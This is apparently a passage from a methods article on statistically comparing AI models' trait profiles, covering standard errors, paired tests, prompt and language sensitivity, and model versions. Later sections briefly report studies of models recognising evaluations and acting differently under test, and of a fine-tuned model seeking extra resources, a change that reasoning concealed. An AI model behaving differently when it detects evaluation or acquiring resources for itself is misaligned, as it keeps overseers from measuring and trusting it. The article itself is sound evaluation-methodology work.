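The scenario term belongs in the formula only if the researcher wants to generalise beyond the scenarios tested. For a claim about these 20 scenarios only, the standard error is 0.20/√600, or 0.008, but few researchers want to make such a narrow claim. The figure of 0.013 is too small for a claim about honesty in general and too large for a claim about the 20 scenarios.

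The formula also assumes that the scenarios are independent. If the researcher writes three versions of Nadia's decision, with a plumber, a hotel and a dentist, a model that corrects one bill will probably correct the others, so the three versions provide less information than three unrelated scenarios. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, words each question in six ways and counts them as one unit. Trait researchers can likewise set n to the number of different decisions. If one language model wrote all the scenarios from the same few plots, no formula corrects for that.

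### The same scenarios, compared in pairs

If X and Y face different scenarios, X may score higher because it got the easier ones. With the same scenarios, the researcher can subtract Y's score from X's in each scenario and average the differences. A scenario in which honesty is easy raises both scores and cancels out. The standard error of the average difference is

standard error = √(σd²/n + 2σr²/(nm))

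where σd is the standard deviation of the true difference between the models from one scenario to the next. If X leads by exactly 0.10 in every scenario, σd is 0. If X leads by 0.50 in some and trails by 0.30 in others, σd is large.

The next table applies this to the gap of 0.10 with 20 scenarios, 30 runs and the same σs and σr as before. The gap becomes more certain the more often scenarios that are easy for one model are also easy for the other.

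| Correlation between the models' scenario scores | σd | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (or different scenarios) | 0.35 | 0.080 | −0.06 to 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.057 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

In the last row, X is clearly more honest than Y, although their separate intervals (0.61 to 0.83 for X and 0.51 to 0.73 for Y) overlap a good deal. To check whether two models differ, readers need the interval for the difference, which few publications give. Readers often take overlap between the separate intervals to mean that the models don't differ.

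The same formula gives the number of scenarios a comparison needs. With a correlation of 0.50 and 30 runs, a researcher needs about 50 scenarios for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.10, and about 200 for a gap of 0.05. Many trait tests have 10 or 20 scenarios per trait, which is enough to detect only large differences.

Pairing doesn't remove the third source of variation, the models' reactions to particular scenarios. If σd is large, the researcher should report which scenarios X scores higher in and which Y does, as with the plumber and hotel stories.

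Kaplan recommends a simple check, the *null test*, in which the researcher compares two separate samples from the same model as if they came from two models. The difference should be close to zero. In the example, it would typically be about 0.012, so a gap of 0.01 between X and Y would not be evidence of a real difference. However, the null test uses the same 20 scenarios both times, so it can't detect whether those scenarios happen to suit X.

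Kaplan also measured the sources of noise in his own tests of two small models. Most of the noise came from the tested models and little from the judge model, so asking more questions would have improved precision more than using a better judge. This result covers only random error, not the bias of a judge that consistently favours one company's style.

### Many traits and many models

Comparing every pair of ten models on eight traits takes 360 comparisons, 45 for each trait. If none of the models really differed, about 18 comparisons would still pass the usual 5% significance test, so someone who publishes the most striking ones will usually be publishing chance results.

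The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A gap then has to be nearly four standard errors wide instead of two, so the researcher will miss many real differences. A milder method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. The researcher sorts the 360 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/360, where k is its position in the list, and accepts all the comparisons up to that point. If 40 gaps pass, about two are likely to be false. This method seems better for a broad survey of models, where one wrong entry does little harm. The Bonferroni correction is appropriate for a claim that one company's model is less honest than another's.

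Neither correction works if the researcher tests 20 traits but counts only the eight in the final report. Naming one or two comparisons in advance avoids most of the problem.

### New wording and a new order

A standard error from repeated runs does not reflect the effect of changes that the researcher never made. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests many such changes, using the same 71 questionnaire statements that TRAIT started from. The abstract gives the number of models as 25, but the methods section lists 29, from Gemma 3 1B to DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Most of the comparisons involve 23 models, only four of which have more than 50 billion parameters.

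The researchers presented the statements in 250 random orders, keeping the earlier statements and answers in the conversation. They also wrote 100 paraphrases of each statement, removed the conversation history, assigned personas, and switched step-by-step reasoning on and off. They set the temperature to 0 in all but the reasoning experiment, so that almost all of the variation would come from these changes rather than chance.

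Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Keeping the conversation history made models below 50 billion parameters much less consistent and larger ones more consistent. Paraphrasing increased variation in the larger models' answers more than reordering did. Reasoning usually increased variation too, apparently because the models gave different justifications each time. Answers to statements rewritten for language models, such as "Focuses on negative aspects" in place of "Is depressed, blue", varied as much as answers to the originals.

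The results for the largest models don't fully support Tosato and colleagues' suggestion that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. A model that answers 4 in nine of ten orders and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. That figure is for a single statement, and if the changes in different statements are independent, the average of nine statements has a standard deviation of only 0.1. This is still enough to change the ranking of models that all describe themselves as agreeable and calm. Variation is a serious problem for the small models, which varied more.

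Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports that a chatbot in a University of Mainz study answered very consistently when the researchers repeated the same questions a day later. This seems to contradict these results, but a model can be consistent when a test is repeated unchanged, which is much easier, and still be inconsistent when the questions are reordered and reworded.

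Researchers can prevent order effects by starting a new conversation for each scenario. The wording can still affect the results, so they should write several versions of each scenario and count them as one.

### Whether the order survives a new context

Models may still be comparable when their scores change with the context, as long as they keep their order. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the order holds, using characters in place of models. Each of 21 models played 60 characters from Tolkien's books and, separately, 50 real people. A second copy of the model, acting as a user, opened a conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three messages, the character answered a question about its values, such as tradition or benevolence.

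*Rank-order stability* is the correlation between the characters' order on a value after one topic and their order after another. It is high if, for example, Gandalf is more benevolent than Saruman whether they have just discussed chess or poetry. Kovač and colleagues averaged the correlations over all pairs of topics and all ten values. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct scored highest, with 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. In studies of humans, who had years to change between measurements, the figure was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28.

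Mixtral's stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43, but each character still ranked its own values in much the same way from topic to topic. The researchers conclude that the characters drifted towards a common profile.

The stability of the characters' choices depended on the task. When they decided how many of ten coins to give a beggar, the highest correlation between topics was 0.31. When they found a bag and could steal it, hand it to a bartender or return it to its owner, the highest was 0.16. Both are below the highest correlation for values. But when the models played real people and planned how much time to devote to religious practices, the highest was 0.68. Some of the instability in the first two tasks may be noise, since random errors lower a correlation even if the topic has no effect. Repeating the test with the same topic would show how much of it is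 noise.

All 21 models are now old. The researchers have continued the test with newer models on the Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, which gives each character its own topic and adds longer conversations based on Reddit posts. The method is still useful for trait profiles, because researchers can rank models instead of the characters that Kovač and colleagues ranked. If ten models keep their honesty ranking after unrelated conversations about chess and poetry, a buyer can rely on that ranking much more than on one from a single context.

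### The language of the conversation

Translating a scenario also changes its wording, and users produce such variations every day. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave a 60-statement Big Five questionnaire to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat, with 30 runs per language. All five answered in English and Mandarin, and Le Chat also answered in French. The study appeared in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026 and was reported by Digital Trends.

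The changes were measurable but tiny. On open-mindedness, ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 out of 5 in English and 4.81 in Mandarin, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.83 and 4.81. DeepSeek leads by 0.09 in English, and the two tie in Mandarin. This difference is too small to notice in conversation, but it would change the models' ranking on a leaderboard. The study couldn't separate the effect of language from the effects of translation, training data or model design.

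The test language affects some models' scores more than others'. *Beyond BFI* (2025) describes a pessimism test in which models associate words with comedy or tragedy. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.30 in English and 0.47 in Chinese, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed. A comparison in English alone would not show this difference.

The best evidence on conversations with real users comes from Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026). Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had asked for something subjective, such as advice about a job. The conversations were split equally between Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and covered 20 languages. A Claude model marked which of 339 values appeared in each of Claude's responses, and the researchers condensed the marks into four scales, including one from deference to caution and another from warmth to rigour.

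Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic points out that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who ask for feedback on the same business plan could get different ideas of how good it is. The company doesn't yet know why the values shift. It also doesn't know how much of the shift is desirable, since languages have different norms of politeness.

The models also differed, with Sonnet 4.6 scoring 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.24 towards caution. With roughly 100,000 conversations per model, this gap of 0.38 is too large to be due to chance. But it is small compared with the variation between single conversations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time.

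The conversations also weren't the same for each model, so Anthropic couldn't compare them in pairs. Instead, it adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. This is weaker than pairing because people who choose Opus may differ in other ways. The Decoder adds that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after these adjustments, and that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models compared, assigned the labels.

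### Settings and versions

Two researchers can get different profiles from the same model by running it differently. The most obvious cause is the system prompt. Brady's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show how far a few moral instructions can shift a model's decisions. A chatbot on a company's website usually has a long system prompt, but the same model has none by default when a researcher calls it directly, so the two profiles aren't comparable.

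*Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) reports that six models' scores for neuroticism and extraversion changed with the temperature. Some researchers set the temperature to 0 to remove the variation between runs, but Miller advises against this. A model that corrects Nadia's invoice in 70% of runs at normal temperature would correct it every time at 0, because it would always choose the more likely option. Its score for that scenario would rise from 0.70 to 1, while its score for a scenario with a rate of 0.40 would fall to 0. The runs would agree perfectly, but the scenario scores would be further apart, which would increase σs, the larger part of the standard error. The average can also change. In one of Miller's examples, it rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

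Reasoning can hide a difference between models altogether. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested how often the model sought extra resources for itself or complied with harmful requests. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice gave answers no worse than one trained only on correct advice. Behaviour worsened steadily with the share of harmful advice when reasoning was off. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of this change. Kaplan tested one small, deliberately altered model, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. Still, many operators shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a profile measured at full reasoning may not describe the product they sell.

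A model's name isn't enough to identify it either, because companies update models without renaming them. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. Most companies offer versions with a fixed date, and a comparison should use those. Dated versions of the same model can still differ slightly. In *Stick to your Role!*, the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 was a little less stable than the November 2023 version in every experiment.

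### Is it the same test for every model?

A comparison assumes that the scenarios measure the same thing in X as in Y. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance* and check it before they compare, say, two countries on one questionnaire. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero et al., 2026) raises the question for Big Five tests of language models, and it is at least as pressing for scenarios. One model may read Nadia's invoice as a quiz about ethics, another as a request for advice, and a third as the opening of a short story, in which a character who keeps the money is more interesting than one who rings the plumber. Their scores would then come from three different tasks, so a difference between them might not reflect a difference in traits.

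Many current models can tell when they are being tested, and this ability grows with model size, according to 2025 studies that Kaplan reviews. A newer, larger model may therefore recognise a scenario as a test when its predecessor did not. If honesty scores rise from one generation to the next, part of the increase could come from the newer model recognising more of the tests.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test, so such a change can occur. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that when reasoning models remark that they are being tested, the remark has little effect on what they do. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on the recognition are separate abilities, so a model may have one without the other. In Kaplan's experiments,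 the questions that looked most like tests showed no less change than the rest, though he doesn't rule out an effect. At least one outside evaluator has withheld a verdict on a model because it appeared to recognise the evaluation.

This is a reason to check whether artificial scenarios affect the comparison, not to assume that they do. The researcher can present the same decisions as a lettered quiz, as a user's own problem and as a task with a mock email account, and see whether the gap between X and Y persists. People can also rate how artificial each scenario looks. If X's lead comes entirely from the most artificial ones, it may reflect X's response to tests more than its honesty. Asking the model itself is less reliable than these checks.

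### A checklist for comparisons

A published comparison of trait profiles should include the following information. The more items are missing, the more cautiously a reader can treat any difference between models.

1. The number of different decisions per trait, the number of wordings of each, and the number of runs. All models should face the same set, with a new conversation for each scenario.
2. The gap between two models with its paired confidence interval, which the researcher calculates from decisions and not from single runs.
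3. The gap in plain units, such as dollars or the share of honest choices, so that the choice of scale can't inflate it.
4. The result of a null test, in which one model appears twice.
5. The number of comparisons the researcher made, including unpublished ones, and the correction for them.
6. The dated version of each model, the date of the test, the system prompt, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the language.
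7. The order of the models in at least one other wording, context or format, including one that looks less like a test.
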